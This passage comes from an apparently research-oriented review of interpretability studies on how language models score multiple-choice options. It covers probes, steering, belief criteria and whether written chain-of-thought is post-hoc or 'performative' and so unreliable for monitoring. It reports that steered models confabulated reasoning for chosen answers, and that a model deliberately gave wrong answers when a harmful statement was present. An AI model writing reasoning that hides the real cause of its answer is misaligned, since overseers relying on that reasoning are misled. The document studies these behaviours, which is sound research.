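The two studies agree about prompts with the question last, where the model can't have stored a correctness score as it read the options. For prompts with the question first, the LessWrong post infers that the main mechanism stays the same, while Sen Sharma and colleagues find that it changes.

Both sets of results could be right if the same heads respond to different signals in the two orders. Suppose a head's attention score for an option is the sum of two terms, one for the stored flag and one for how well the option matches the criterion in the query. The table uses invented numbers for the gas example. "Copied" means that the query comes from a prompt that asks which gas makes up most of the air and has the question and options in the same order.

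| Order | Query | Carbon dioxide: flag + match | Nitrogen: flag + match | Option selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question first | Original | 4 + 1 = 5 | 0 + 0 = 0 | Carbon dioxide |
| Question first | Copied | 4 + 0 = 4 | 0 + 1 = 1 | Carbon dioxide |
| Options first | Original | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 + 0 = 0 | Carbon dioxide |
| Options first | Copied | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 3 = 3 | Nitrogen |

The head selects the option in all four rows, but copying the query changes the selection only when the options come first. So a head may still be important when copying its query has no effect. It would also be listed as important for both orders, as the post found.

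Gemma's results when the two prompts had different orders fit this explanation. Copying queries from a prompt with the question last into one with the question first worked in 41% of cases, possibly because a strong criterion sometimes outweighed the flag. Copying in the opposite direction worked in 19%, which suggests that the query contains a weaker criterion when the question comes first.

Another possibility is that one set of heads finds flagged options, the filter heads match options to the criterion, and the same later heads copy the letter in both cases. This would also produce the post's nearly identical lists. Disabling the filter heads in prompts with the question first would help decide between the two explanations. If accuracy drops sharply, the filter heads probably read the flags too. If accuracy stays about the same, other heads can read them. Sen Sharma and colleagues' ablation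 results are for prompts with the question last.

The flag experiments are stronger evidence than the lists of heads for the claim that models use stored scores when they can, because changing the stored information changed the answer. However, these experiments used simple questions about categories, which the model answered by naming the item. The newline edits by Wong and colleagues help fill this gap, because their prompts also put the question first but the model answered with a letter. None of these studies has shown that the match flag and the correctness direction are the same signal.

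### Experiments to run in both orders

After finding a correctness direction with the question first, a researcher should use it to score the same options with the question last. The scores should be much less accurate, but they may still beat chance, because Balepur and colleagues found that models can often pick the right option on ARC without seeing the question.

This complication goes away if each list of options has four questions, with a different option correct for each. With the options first, the scores are the same for all four questions, so the same option always scores highest and is correct exactly once. Top-1 accuracy must therefore be 25%, and AUC must be 0.5. Any other result means the code is reading the wrong tokens or the prompts differ before the question.

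A third layout puts the options first, then the question, then the options again. Only the second copy of each option can have a score that depends on the question. If w gives good scores only at the second copy, those scores reflect how the options relate to the question. If they reflected a cue such as option length, the results would be similar at both copies.

Repeating text also seems to help models answer. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) repeated the whole prompt for seven commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gains on multiple-choice benchmarks were larger when the options came before the question. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length didn't help, so the extra length alone doesn't explain the gains.

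Options that are complete statements need separate treatment. A model can classify "Plants take in carbon dioxide to make sugar" as true without a question, so a truth signal could be present at the end of the option whether the question comes first or last. This helps distinguish a truth signal from a flag for matching the question. If "Which of these statements is false?" comes first, the match flag should be high on the false statement and the truth signal should be low. If the question comes last, only the truth signal can be present at the end of an option, because the model has not yet processed the question.

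The next experiments change the model's activations or attention while it processes a prompt with the question first. The table gives the expected results if the model relies entirely on one mechanism.

| Change, with the question first | If the model uses stored scores | If it matches options to the question at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the score of a wrong option along w | The answer moves to that option | The answer stays the same |
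| Copy the selecting heads' queries from a prompt with the same options and another question | The answer stays the same | The answer follows the other question |
| Block attention from the options to the question | Accuracy falls towards its options-first level | Accuracy hardly changes |

The results will probably fall between these extremes, since Sen Sharma and colleagues found signs of both mechanisms in the same prompts. The blocking experiment needs a control that blocks a similar number of other connections, because Ok and Lee's version evidently did some unrelated damage.

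The flag experiments left open whether the heads respond to an option's score when the options come first. Raising a wrong option's score in those prompts would settle this. The increase should match the usual gap between correct and incorrect options when the question comes first. If the model then chooses the wrong option, the heads respond to the score in both orders, even though the model can't produce a useful score itself when the question comes last. If raising the score changes the answer only when the question comes first, the heads' response depends on the order of the prompt.

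The order also matters when using w to monitor a model. If a user puts the question or an important detail after the options, the scores at the ends of those options won't reflect it. Repeating the options at the end of the prompt would give the monitor scores that reflect the whole prompt, but may also change the model's answer.

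## Testing the effect on written reasoning

The experiments so far read the model's answer straight after the prompt, but many models first write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls this reasoning post-hoc if the conclusion was already certain before the model began writing. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) lists post-hoc reasoning as one of three problems that can make written reasoning unreliable for monitoring.

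Suppose a model settles on carbon dioxide while reading the options and then writes that plants combine carbon dioxide with water to make sugar. The argument is sound, but it doesn't explain the choice if the model would have given the same answer without it. The cause could be something the model didn't write down, such as a hint from the user.

Option scores could be a source of post-hoc answers because they exist before the model writes its first word. Wong and colleagues found a correctness signal at the newlines after the options. The activations there stay the same while the model writes, and every later token can attend to them. A high score for carbon dioxide could therefore shape the reasoning that leads to the answer. Attention heads could also use the score when the model gives its letter, regardless of the reasoning.

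Lanham and colleagues tested for post-hoc reasoning using only text. They cut the reasoning short or added mistakes to it, then checked whether the answer changed. On some tasks the models did not use the reasoning at all, and on others they relied on it heavily. Tests like these can show that an answer doesn't depend on the reasoning, but not what it depends on instead.

### Steering towards one option

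*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs…* used the correctness direction to look for that other cause. It reports evidence of post-hoc reasoning in models from three families. When the researchers steered the models towards an option along this direction, the models confabulated, meaning they made up reasoning to support that option. In the gas example, if researchers raised the score of "oxygen", the model might write that plants make sugar out of oxygen. Post-hoc reasoning was less common on questions that need step-by-step mathematics. In the abstract, the researchers call this account of the mechanism preliminary.

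Steering changed the reasoning, which suggests that the direction affects more than the choice of letter. If steering had only made one letter more likely at the end, the reasoning would still have supported the original answer.

The strength of the evidence depends on where the researcher adds the steering vector. If they add it only at the options' tokens, it can affect the reasoning only through attention to those tokens. A change in the reasoning would then be good evidence that the model uses its option scores while it writes. If they also add the vector while the model writes, it can influence each word directly, so a change is weaker evidence that the model uses those scores.

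### Predicting a yes-or-no answer before the reasoning

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, by Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, measures a similar effect in a simpler setting. They tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from some premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a statement about sports is plausible. The prompt listed "yes" and "no" as options A and B in random order and ended with "Let's think step by step:".

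They read the activation at that last colon. They labeled each question with the final answer the model went on to give, "yes" or "no", and used the difference between the two groups' mean activations as their direction. Because the options were in random order, the probe could not simply learn a letter. Each probe used 500 training questions and 500 test questions.

The table gives the results by task. The gain is the average over the five models, and the other columns give the range across models. The last two columns come from a separate test on 50 correct answers per model and task, in which Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with dots or with reasoning that implied the opposite answer.

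| Task | Accuracy gain from reasoning | AUC before reasoning | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 1.2 points | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | −0.2 points | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 9.4 points | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 9.7 points | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Cox and colleagues suggest that it was lower on logical deduction because models work out those answers while they write. The results don't fit this explanation neatly, because reasoning helped about as much on sports questions, where the AUC was much higher. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing from reasoning on logical deduction, yet its AUC was only 0.69. It was right just 62% of the time, so many of its answers may have been close to random,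 which would make them impossible for any probe to predict.

An AUC near 1 also doesn't prove that the model had reached an answer by the colon. One of the anachronism questions describes a soldier at Iwo Jima speaking into an iPhone, and a probe could do well on such questions by detecting modern objects. Cox and colleagues do not compare their probes with a classifier that uses only the question's text.

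The test with dots is better evidence, because the models usually gave the same answer without any reasoning. But on anachronisms, the models followed misleading reasoning more than half the time, even though they hardly needed the reasoning. A developer who reads the model's answer before the reasoning starts would have a good prediction of the final answer, but the reasoning could still change that answer.

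### Steering the yes-or-no answer

Cox and colleagues next took questions that each model had answered correctly and steered the model towards the wrong answer by adding a multiple of the direction at every token after the prompt. As a control, they added random vectors of the same length at right angles to the direction.

The direction changed more answers than the random vectors did, by a large margin in most combinations of model and task. As for the random vectors, the share of answers they changed levelled off at around 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two options. The difference between the direction and the random vectors was clearest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, mainly because random vectors had less effect on these larger models.

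The researchers then used GPT-5-mini to judge whether the reasoning behind the changed answers contained a false premise and whether the answers followed from the premises. The shares below are from a random sample of 200 cases.

| Category | False premise | Answer follows | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | Yes | Yes | 23.5% |
| Non-entailment | No | No | 20% |
| Hallucination | Yes | No | 54% |
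| Sound reasoning | No | Yes | 2.5% |

In one case of confabulation, the model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which made a sentence about him seem plausible. In one case of non-entailment, the model correctly noted that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand but then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

Finding confabulation and non-entailment is only weakly informative, because the steered answers were all wrong and valid steps from true premises can't lead to a wrong answer. Every case therefore had to fall into one of the first three categories, and the few that GPT-5-mini classified as sound must have been misclassified. Only the proportions could have come out differently. It would help to compare them with the proportions for mistakes that the same models make without steering, but Cox and colleagues classified only answers that steering had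 changed.

The proportions also depend on steering strength. Hallucination became more common as the strength increased, and the sample combines many strengths. GPT-5-mini gave the same label in 81.5% of cases when it judged the sample again. Some of its labels are debatable. For example, it labeled a model's claim that telling on people is the same as whistleblowing as a false premise, but that is partly a matter of opinion.

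### Other explanations for the changed answers

Cox and colleagues argue that steering does more than damage the model's ability to reason. If it only caused damage, they say, random vectors of the same length would work as well as the direction, and the model would struggle to choose a false premise that fits the wrong answer. This is convincing for confabulation, but hallucination was more than twice as common in the sample, so steering probably caused some damage as well.

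The direction might instead represent something that affects the reasoning, which then determines the answer. Cox and colleagues point to cases of non-entailment, where steering changes the answer but the reasoning stays correct. In these cases, steering must have affected the answer other than through the written reasoning.

However, Cox and colleagues were still adding the vector when the model produced its final answer. The vector could have pushed the model towards "yes" at that token even if the model's activations did not encode an answer before the reasoning. They acknowledge this and suggest testing it by stopping the steering just before the final answer. They argue that the direction must still represent more than a preference for one answer token, since steering also changes the premises in the reasoning. When they multiplied the direction by the model's output matrix, the top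 tokens included "impossible" for anachronisms and "unacceptable" for social questions, though many others had no clear connection to the task.

They conclude that the direction probably represents a general concept, such as plausibility, that determines the answer to a particular question. This explains the top tokens but also suggests another explanation for the confabulation. Constant steering towards "plausible" might make "basketball" more likely after "Lionel Messi is a" because that word fits the rest of the question. The model would then be reasoning from a premise that the steering had altered, rather than producing reasons for an answer it had already chosen. Steering only before the reasoning starts would help distinguish these explanations.

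Cox and colleagues provide evidence that a model can have an answer before it reasons, but their study can't show whether the model also stores a score at the end of each option. They read one number at the end of the prompt, and raising it makes "yes" more likely and "no" less likely. For the question about gases, a researcher would need to know how the model rates oxygen, carbon monoxide, carbon dioxide and nitrogen separately.

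### Models trained to reason

Most of the strongest current models are trained to reason at length before answering, but the five models were not. Cox and colleagues therefore repeated their experiments on GPT-OSS 20B, which was trained this way. The AUC exceeded 0.9 only on the anachronisms task, and even there, steering changed barely more answers than random vectors did. The researchers suggest that such models depend more on their written reasoning because their training rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers.

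Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found larger effects in other models of this type. They tested whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B had decided to call an external tool before they started reasoning. On two benchmarks, a linear probe predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 for both models. The probe's accuracy fell early in the reasoning and then recovered. Its predictions before the reasoning matched its predictions at the end more than 80% of the time.

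The strongest steering changed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of the push. Steering with vectors from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explained that it couldn't play the song. With steering, its reasoning ended in a decision to set the volume to 100. Esakkiraja and colleagues report that the reasoning often justified the new decision instead of contradicting it.

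The high AUC calls for some caution because the prompts in one benchmark sometimes listed no tools, and a probe can predict that a model won't call a tool when there are none to call. The steering also continued throughout the reasoning, as in the study by Cox and colleagues. Even so, the result suggests that training a model to reason doesn't reliably prevent steering from changing its decisions.

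### When the answer becomes readable on easy and hard questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked the answer through the reasoning of two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They used four-option questions from a checked version of MMLU and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

The researchers predicted the model's final letter at many points in its reasoning, using three methods. In the first, a probe combined the activations of the tokens so far, using learned weights. In the second, called forced answering, they cut off the reasoning and made the model choose a letter immediately. In the third, they used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor to check whether the text so far had indicated an answer.

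On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were often correct from the start, while the monitor matched their accuracy only later. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning, because the model keeps writing as if it had not settled on an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

To measure this, they compared how quickly the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between the slopes was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. A value near zero means that the text revealed the answer about as fast as the activations did. The values for GPT-OSS were 0.435 and 0.227, so its reasoning on the hard questions also seems to have been partly performative. These numbers depend on the monitor as well as the model, since the monitor could decline to answer until the text indicated an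 answer.

The contrast between easy and hard questions is plausible. Many MMLU questions require only a fact, which a model could retrieve while reading the options. Larger models also store more facts, and consistent with this, the probe could read the answer earlier in DeepSeek-R1 than in smaller models trained on its outputs. In the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning.

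Some of the reasoning on MMLU was not performative. In 215 of 522 responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe was at least 90% confident in one answer throughout. Steps in which the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation made up 2.0% of the steps in these responses and 4.5% in the others. This ratio of about two to one is weaker than the abstract's claim that such steps occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction. The steps also did not consistently come before or after a shift.

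The probe can also be used to stop reasoning early. Ending DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on MMLU once the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy, so the rest of the text was mostly unnecessary for getting the answer right. Discussing an earlier study of mathematics problems, Nwadike and colleagues caution that a probe used this way may partly detect answers the model memorised from public benchmarks. MMLU is also public, so this concern could apply here too. They also note that stopping early does not test whether the signal has a causal effect, because nobody changes the signal.

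Ordinary linear probes on single tokens did barely better than chance in this study. Boppana and colleagues suggest that a token in the middle of long reasoning is unlikely to carry the final answer consistently. Linear probes succeed at the ends of options, where the token always has the same role, so a correctness direction fitted at those newlines may not work on the text that follows.

### Why mathematics may be different

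An option can get an accurate score before the reasoning starts only if the model can evaluate it while reading the prompt, which is harder when the answer takes several steps. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) tested this with problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". They trained a separate linear probe for every token position and layer to read the value of each variable.

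Before Qwen2.5-7B began its written reasoning, the best probe identified the final answer in 17% to 36% of cases, depending on the type of problem. During the reasoning, the best probe identified it in 95% to 100% of cases. Probes could read the intermediate value B = 5 about half the time before the reasoning, so the model had apparently made some progress by then. Eight other models showed the same overall pattern. Kudo and colleagues also replaced some activations with ones from a different problem. The final answer changed when they replaced activations in the written reasoning, but not when they replaced those in the problem.

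These problems had no answer options, so the study supports the workshop paper's finding about mathematics only indirectly. Options might help a model answer early, since it can sometimes check a number without calculating it, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to do with "18+5=23". This is harder when one sum depends on another.

*Measuring beliefs of language models during chain of thought*, a post on LessWrong, tested Qwen1.5 models on simple mathematics questions with three answer options each. Reasoning raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 42% to 88%. Linear probes could hardly predict which option a model would choose until the calculated result appeared in the text.

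The post also shows that a model can reach the same answer consistently without its reasoning being post-hoc. When a model had reached the right answer, new reasoning sampled from any point in the original almost always led to the same answer, except in the smallest model. The answer was predictable because the model could do the calculation reliably.

These probes' failure is weaker evidence than Kudo and colleagues' results. The post's probes also failed on CommonsenseQA, even at the end of the reasoning, although the models could often give the answer early when prompted for it, which suggests that the probes missed information that was there. Kudo and colleagues' probes worked well on the same problems once the reasoning had started, so their failure beforehand more likely means that the answer wasn't there yet.

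A probe can seem promising because it has learned a model's preference for certain answer letters. In the post, probes that predicted a model's intermediate answers gave outputs that split into two groups early in the reasoning. The models preferred different letters at different sentences, and the probes had learned these preferences. The split largely disappeared after the training data was balanced.

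### When a model reopens its answer

Reasoning models often return to an answer after proposing it. In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied this in three 32-billion-parameter models on five benchmarks. They counted answer proposals, sentences where the model reaches an answer and could plausibly stop. In 84% to 89% of responses, every proposal gave the same answer, though these responses averaged about five to nine proposals.

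Such repetition looks performative, but it doesn't show that the answer came before the reasoning, because the model may have worked the answer out before first proposing it. The count also leaves out tentative suggestions such as "Maybe the answer is X", so the models probably considered other answers more often than these figures indicate.

To find out what makes a model stop reasoning, Cheng and colleagues prompted it to rate its confidence from 0 to 9 after each proposal. They computed a direction by subtracting the mean activation for low ratings from the mean for high ratings. Adding this direction, starting at a proposal midway through the reasoning, shortened the rest of the response by an average of 1,323 tokens and about four proposals. Subtracting it added 2,511 tokens and nearly five proposals. Neither change affected accuracy much.

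In two of the three models, the projection onto this direction without steering was higher when the model was about to stop, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.64. There was no correlation in the third model, although steering worked there too. Unlike a correctness direction, this direction reflects confidence in the latest proposal and can't rank options the model has not proposed.

Option scores can't show changes during the reasoning, because the score of carbon dioxide at position 30 is fixed once the model has read the prompt. If the model later writes "Wait, maybe it's nitrogen", any new evaluation must be in the activations of later tokens. A researcher could pause the reasoning at several points, add the list of options again and score each option at its newline in the added list. The added list might cause the model to evaluate the options, so it would be best to do this on copies of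 the response and let the original continue without it.

### Testing reasoning without steering it towards an answer

Steering can show that a model is able to write reasoning for an answer a researcher has chosen, but not how often it writes post-hoc reasoning on its own. Cheng and colleagues similarly note that their direction can change whether a model backtracks even if the model doesn't normally rely on it as much. Steering towards a wrong answer is also unusual because the model has to argue against what it would otherwise conclude. When a model's early answer is right, it can support that answer with true premises, so its post-hoc reasoning may not look suspicious.

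A more direct test would start from ordinary responses and remove one possible cause of the answer at a time. The researcher can remove the effect of the option scores by setting all four to their average before the reasoning starts, which keeps them within their normal range. The researcher can remove the effect of the reasoning by replacing it with dots, as Cox and colleagues did. The table shows the expected results if the answer depends only on the scores or only on the reasoning.

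| Change | If the answer depends on the option scores | If the answer depends on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the reasoning with dots | Same answer | Answer often changes |
| Equalise the scores, then let the model write new reasoning | Answer often changes | Same answer |

The model might still answer correctly after either change alone if it had the answer before reasoning and can also work it out in its reasoning. Making both changes at once should then bring accuracy close to guessing. If accuracy stays high even then, the model must have another copy of the signal, perhaps at the last word of each option.

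The share of questions in the first column would estimate how often the reasoning is post-hoc without steering. If the workshop paper is right, this share should be higher on easy factual questions than on multi-step mathematics. Each change needs a control, such as an equally large edit along a random direction. Models sample their reasoning with some randomness, so the researcher also needs to know how often the answer changes between two ordinary runs.

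## Judging whether the score is the model's belief

A correctness score can rank options well and affect the model's answer without being a belief. In the gas example, a high score for carbon dioxide could mean that the model believes carbon dioxide is the right answer. It could also mean that carbon dioxide is plausible to mention when discussing plants, that the model is about to answer "C", or that an examiner would mark "C" as right. These usually go together, so we can only distinguish them in the unusual cases where they don't.

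One way to find out which of two answers a person thinks is more likely to be correct is to offer a choice between a bet that pays a dollar if A is correct and one that pays a dollar if C is correct. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that this doesn't work with a language model, which can't receive the money and may not care about it. They suggest looking instead in the model's activations, which researchers can read and edit, for a representation of truth that the model uses, along with other information, to produce its output. They propose four criteria for calling such a representation belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

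| Criterion | Requirement | Test on option scores |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The mark is mostly right about things the model should know | Correct options score highest on easy, settled questions |
| Coherence | It is consistent across rewordings and logically related claims | Probabilities computed from the scores add up to about one, and "CO₂" scores about the same as "carbon dioxide" |
| Uniformity | One way of reading it works across subjects | The same w works for science, history and arithmetic |
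| Use | The model uses it as a belief when deciding what to write | Raising a wrong option's score changes the answer letter and also other text that depends on the answer |

### What accuracy leaves open

Herrmann and Levinstein include accuracy because true beliefs would help explain why a model performs well. They apply it only to questions the model should be able to answer. Someone trying to understand an unknown language would likewise start with remarks about whether it is raining, not about monetary policy.

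Many other properties coincide with truth on settled questions. "Plants take in carbon dioxide" is true, but it is also easy to verify online, accepted by scientists and believed by most people in Western countries. A direction that tracks any of these properties instead of truth would also pass the test.

In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested a probing method by Azaria and Mitchell, whose training statements included "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations. The probes were over 80% accurate on statements of common facts but only 40% to 60% accurate on negated ones, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", even after training on other negated sentences.

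### Whether the scores behave like probabilities

Testing coherence doesn't require an answer key. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should still add up to one. So should the probabilities of the options in any question with exactly one correct answer.

The scores first have to become probabilities. One way is to compute

pₖ = σ(a·sₖ + c)

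for each option k, with a and c fitted on separate questions. A softmax over the four scores would be unsuitable because it forces the total to be one. With a = 2 and c = −4, the invented scores from the first example (0.6, 0.8, 3.4 and −0.2) give probabilities of about 0.06, 0.08, 0.94 and 0.01, which add up to roughly 1.1.

A researcher can compare the totals for real questions with totals for artificial ones, each made from the correct option of one question and an incorrect option from each of three others. If the real totals are closer to one, a high score for one option tends to go with low scores for its competitors, as it should if the model represents that only one of them can be right. The average total over many questions is much less useful, because it will be near one for almost any direction. Fitting a and c makes the average probability match the share of correct options, which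 is one in four.

The causal mask complicates this test, because the score at option A's delimiter can't depend on the other options. Even a rational reader might give "oxygen" a different probability before seeing the other options than after. Listing the options twice and scoring the second copy lets every score depend on the whole list.

The score shouldn't have to be perfectly coherent, because even the probabilities in models' outputs are not. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports tests of whether a model's probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to one. Qwen3.8-27B's total was off by 0.29 when the researchers read the probabilities from the first token of its reply, and by 0.12 when the model wrote them out. Jev, a model that outputs probabilities directly, was off by only 0.06, but its probabilities for three mutually exclusive labels added up to 0.14 too much.

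*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probabilities from activation probes also show little exact coherence. It recommends treating them as estimates of how strongly the model's representations support a claim, not as readings of a single hidden degree of belief. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) adds that a decision maker can sincerely hold beliefs that are not fully consistent. Small inconsistencies are therefore compatible with belief. Large changes after a rewording that keeps the meaning would be more worrying, for instance if replacing "take in" with "absorb" moved the top score from carbon dioxide to nitrogen.

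Coherence alone is also too weak to show that the score is the model's belief, because what most Westerners believe and what is true in a detailed work of fiction are roughly coherent too.

### Uniformity and use

A uniform direction has the same meaning in every subject. If truth pointed along w for questions about cities and along −w for questions about numbers, Herrmann and Levinstein would count that as two different codes. The direction that Wong and colleagues fitted on science questions also worked on colours, so it did well on uniformity. The truth directions that Poulis and colleagues studied did worse, because those for simple facts failed on counting.

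Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a practical requirement. Without it, researchers can't read beliefs on subjects where they don't already know the answers. But a model could also track truth with a different direction for each kind of question. So if one direction fails on counting, that limits what the direction can measure, but the model may still have beliefs about counting.

The newline edits by Wong and colleagues are a good start towards showing that the model uses the score, because changing the score changed the answer letter's logit. But a belief should affect more than the choice of a letter, which Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate with a person who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model then recommends the newspaper, the model was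 probably using that activation as a belief.

An equivalent test for option scores would be to raise the score of "oxygen" and then ask the model which gas a grower should pump into a greenhouse. If the model recommends oxygen, the score affects its advice as well as its choice of letter. If only the letter changes, the score may be part of a mechanism for answering multiple-choice questions.

The right effect also depends on the model's goal. As Herrmann and Levinstein note, true beliefs are as useful for deceiving someone as for informing them. A model whose goal is to mislead the grower needs to represent carbon dioxide as correct to avoid recommending it.

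### Cases where truth, judgement and answer differ

The true option, the option the model judges to be correct and the option it chooses can all be different. The table shows how they can differ in a version of the gas question with only two options, oxygen and carbon dioxide.

| Situation | True option | Model's judgement | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary correct answer | Carbon dioxide | Carbon dioxide | Carbon dioxide |
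| Mistake | Carbon dioxide | Oxygen | Oxygen |
| Deliberately wrong answer | Carbon dioxide | Carbon dioxide | Oxygen |
| Mistaken model that tries to answer wrongly | Carbon dioxide | Oxygen | Carbon dioxide |

If the score is the model's belief, the option in the judgement column should always score highest. Ordinary correct answers can't test this, because the option the model believes is correct is also the true answer and the one it is about to give. When the model is mistaken, its belief differs from the true answer, and when it deliberately answers wrongly, its belief differs from the answer it is about to give. When a mistaken model tries to answer wrongly, its belief differs from both.

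High accuracy can therefore be evidence that the score is not the model's belief. Suppose the model judges oxygen to be correct, but the score is higher for carbon dioxide, which is the right answer. The score is useful to a developer who wants the right answer, but it does not represent what the model believes, unless the model's judgement was measured incorrectly.

### Separating correctness from the model's verdict

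In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Yi-Long Lu collected many cases in which a model's verdict on an answer was wrong. Lu tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems and on questions such as who played a certain character in a film. Each model answered every question eight times. If a model gave both correct and wrong answers to a question, Lu picked one of each and asked the model about each, "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" Lu kept the pair if the model gave "Yes" or "No" a probability of at least 70% for both answers. In the paper's example, a model wrongly answers 197 to "What is 14 × 14?" and then gives "Yes" a probability of 86%.

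This procedure sorts the answers into four groups:

| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | A | B |
| Wrong answer | C | D |

Lu read the activation at the last token of the answer, before the request for a verdict, and computed two directions from the groups' mean activations:

w_judgement = [(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)] / 2

w_correct = [(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)] / 2

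w_judgement compares endorsed with rejected answers while holding correctness fixed, and w_correct compares correct with incorrect answers while holding the model's verdict fixed. Their sum is μ_A − μ_D, the direction one would get from only the cases where the verdict is right. The test used only groups B and C. A direction should rank B above C if it tracks correctness, and C above B if it tracks the model's verdict.

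The table gives the AUC of each direction for the property it was meant to track.

| Test questions | w_judgement | w_correct |
|---|---|---|
| New questions of the same kind | 0.65–0.92 | 0.22–0.48 in seven of eight conditions |
| Films after fitting on mathematics, or the reverse | 0.57–0.93 | 0.17–0.44 |
| MMLU and TruthfulQA | 0.54–0.82 | 0.21–0.49 |

The one exception was Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, where w_correct did better than chance on new questions. Lu also tried the ordinary difference of means, using only correctness labels. When tested on the other kind of question, it ranked endorsed wrong answers above rejected correct ones in all eight conditions, with an AUC between 0.57 and 0.87. So a direction fitted to the answer key can still mostly track the model's own verdict.

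Surprisingly, w_correct did worse than chance. The split into "Yes" and "No" may explain this, because it discards how sure the model was. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 95% for the correct answers it endorses and 80% for the wrong ones. The difference μ_A − μ_C, and therefore w_correct, then partly reflects how sure the model was. Matching the answers on the exact probability of "Yes" would test this explanation. Lu did adjust for the answer's length and for how likely the model was to produce it, and the gap between the two directions remained.

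Such directions may still be useful for predicting correctness despite these results. Groups B and C contain only cases where the verdict was wrong, so any signal behind the verdict will rank them the wrong way round, however well it predicts correctness on ordinary answers. The sample also excludes questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong.

The results mildly support reading the score as the model's belief, because a belief should agree with the model's judgement even when that judgement is wrong. But a yes-or-no verdict is an imperfect measure of judgement. In Lu's sample, Qwen2.5-7B endorsed 75% of its wrong answers in mathematics, and Llama-3.1-8B rejected 67% of its correct answers about films. Lu notes that a verdict may depend on familiarity, fluency or a tendency to respond in a certain way, and that the signal may reflect commitment to an answer as well as a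 check on whether it is correct.

The same test would work for scores at the ends of options. For each option, the researcher would insert its letter as the model's answer in a separate copy of the prompt and ask for a verdict. Lu did this with MMLU and TruthfulQA, but read the activation at the inserted letter. Reading the score at the option's delimiter in the original prompt would rule out commitment to an inserted answer as an explanation for the score, because the model hasn't answered yet at that point. The key comparison is between correct options the model rejects and incorrect options it endorses.

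### A model that withholds the right answer

Lu's cases separate a model's belief from the truth, and the harmful-intent experiment by Goel and colleagues separates it from the model's answer. In that experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku's correct-answer feature usually stayed stronger on the true option even when Haiku chose the other one.

With the harmful statement, Haiku chose the wrong option on about 67 of the 129 questions, and the feature favoured the wrong option on about 9. Even if all 9 were among the 67, the feature favoured an option that Haiku didn't choose on at least 58 questions. This is good evidence that the feature doesn't simply represent the answer Haiku is about to give, because it would then have favoured the wrong option on about half of the questions.

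The feature's total activation on the correct options was lower when the harmful statement was present, although a user's intentions have no bearing on which option is true. The activation therefore can't purely measure the model's confidence. The feature's ranking of the two options is closer to what one would expect of a belief.

Goel and colleagues ask readers to treat the work like preliminary experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting. They have not yet investigated the cases where the feature favoured the wrong option. They report that the base model, the version before Anthropic's later training, answered every question correctly despite the harmful statements, so the tendency to withhold answers appears only after that training.

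The experiment can't separate belief from truth, because Haiku knew all the answers. Suppose Haiku wrongly believes oxygen is correct and tries to withhold the answer from a user with harmful plans. With only two options, it would have to choose carbon dioxide, the true answer. If the feature is more active on oxygen, it tracks neither the truth nor the answer Haiku is about to give, and belief becomes a much better explanation.

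### Separate probes for knowledge and for the chosen answer

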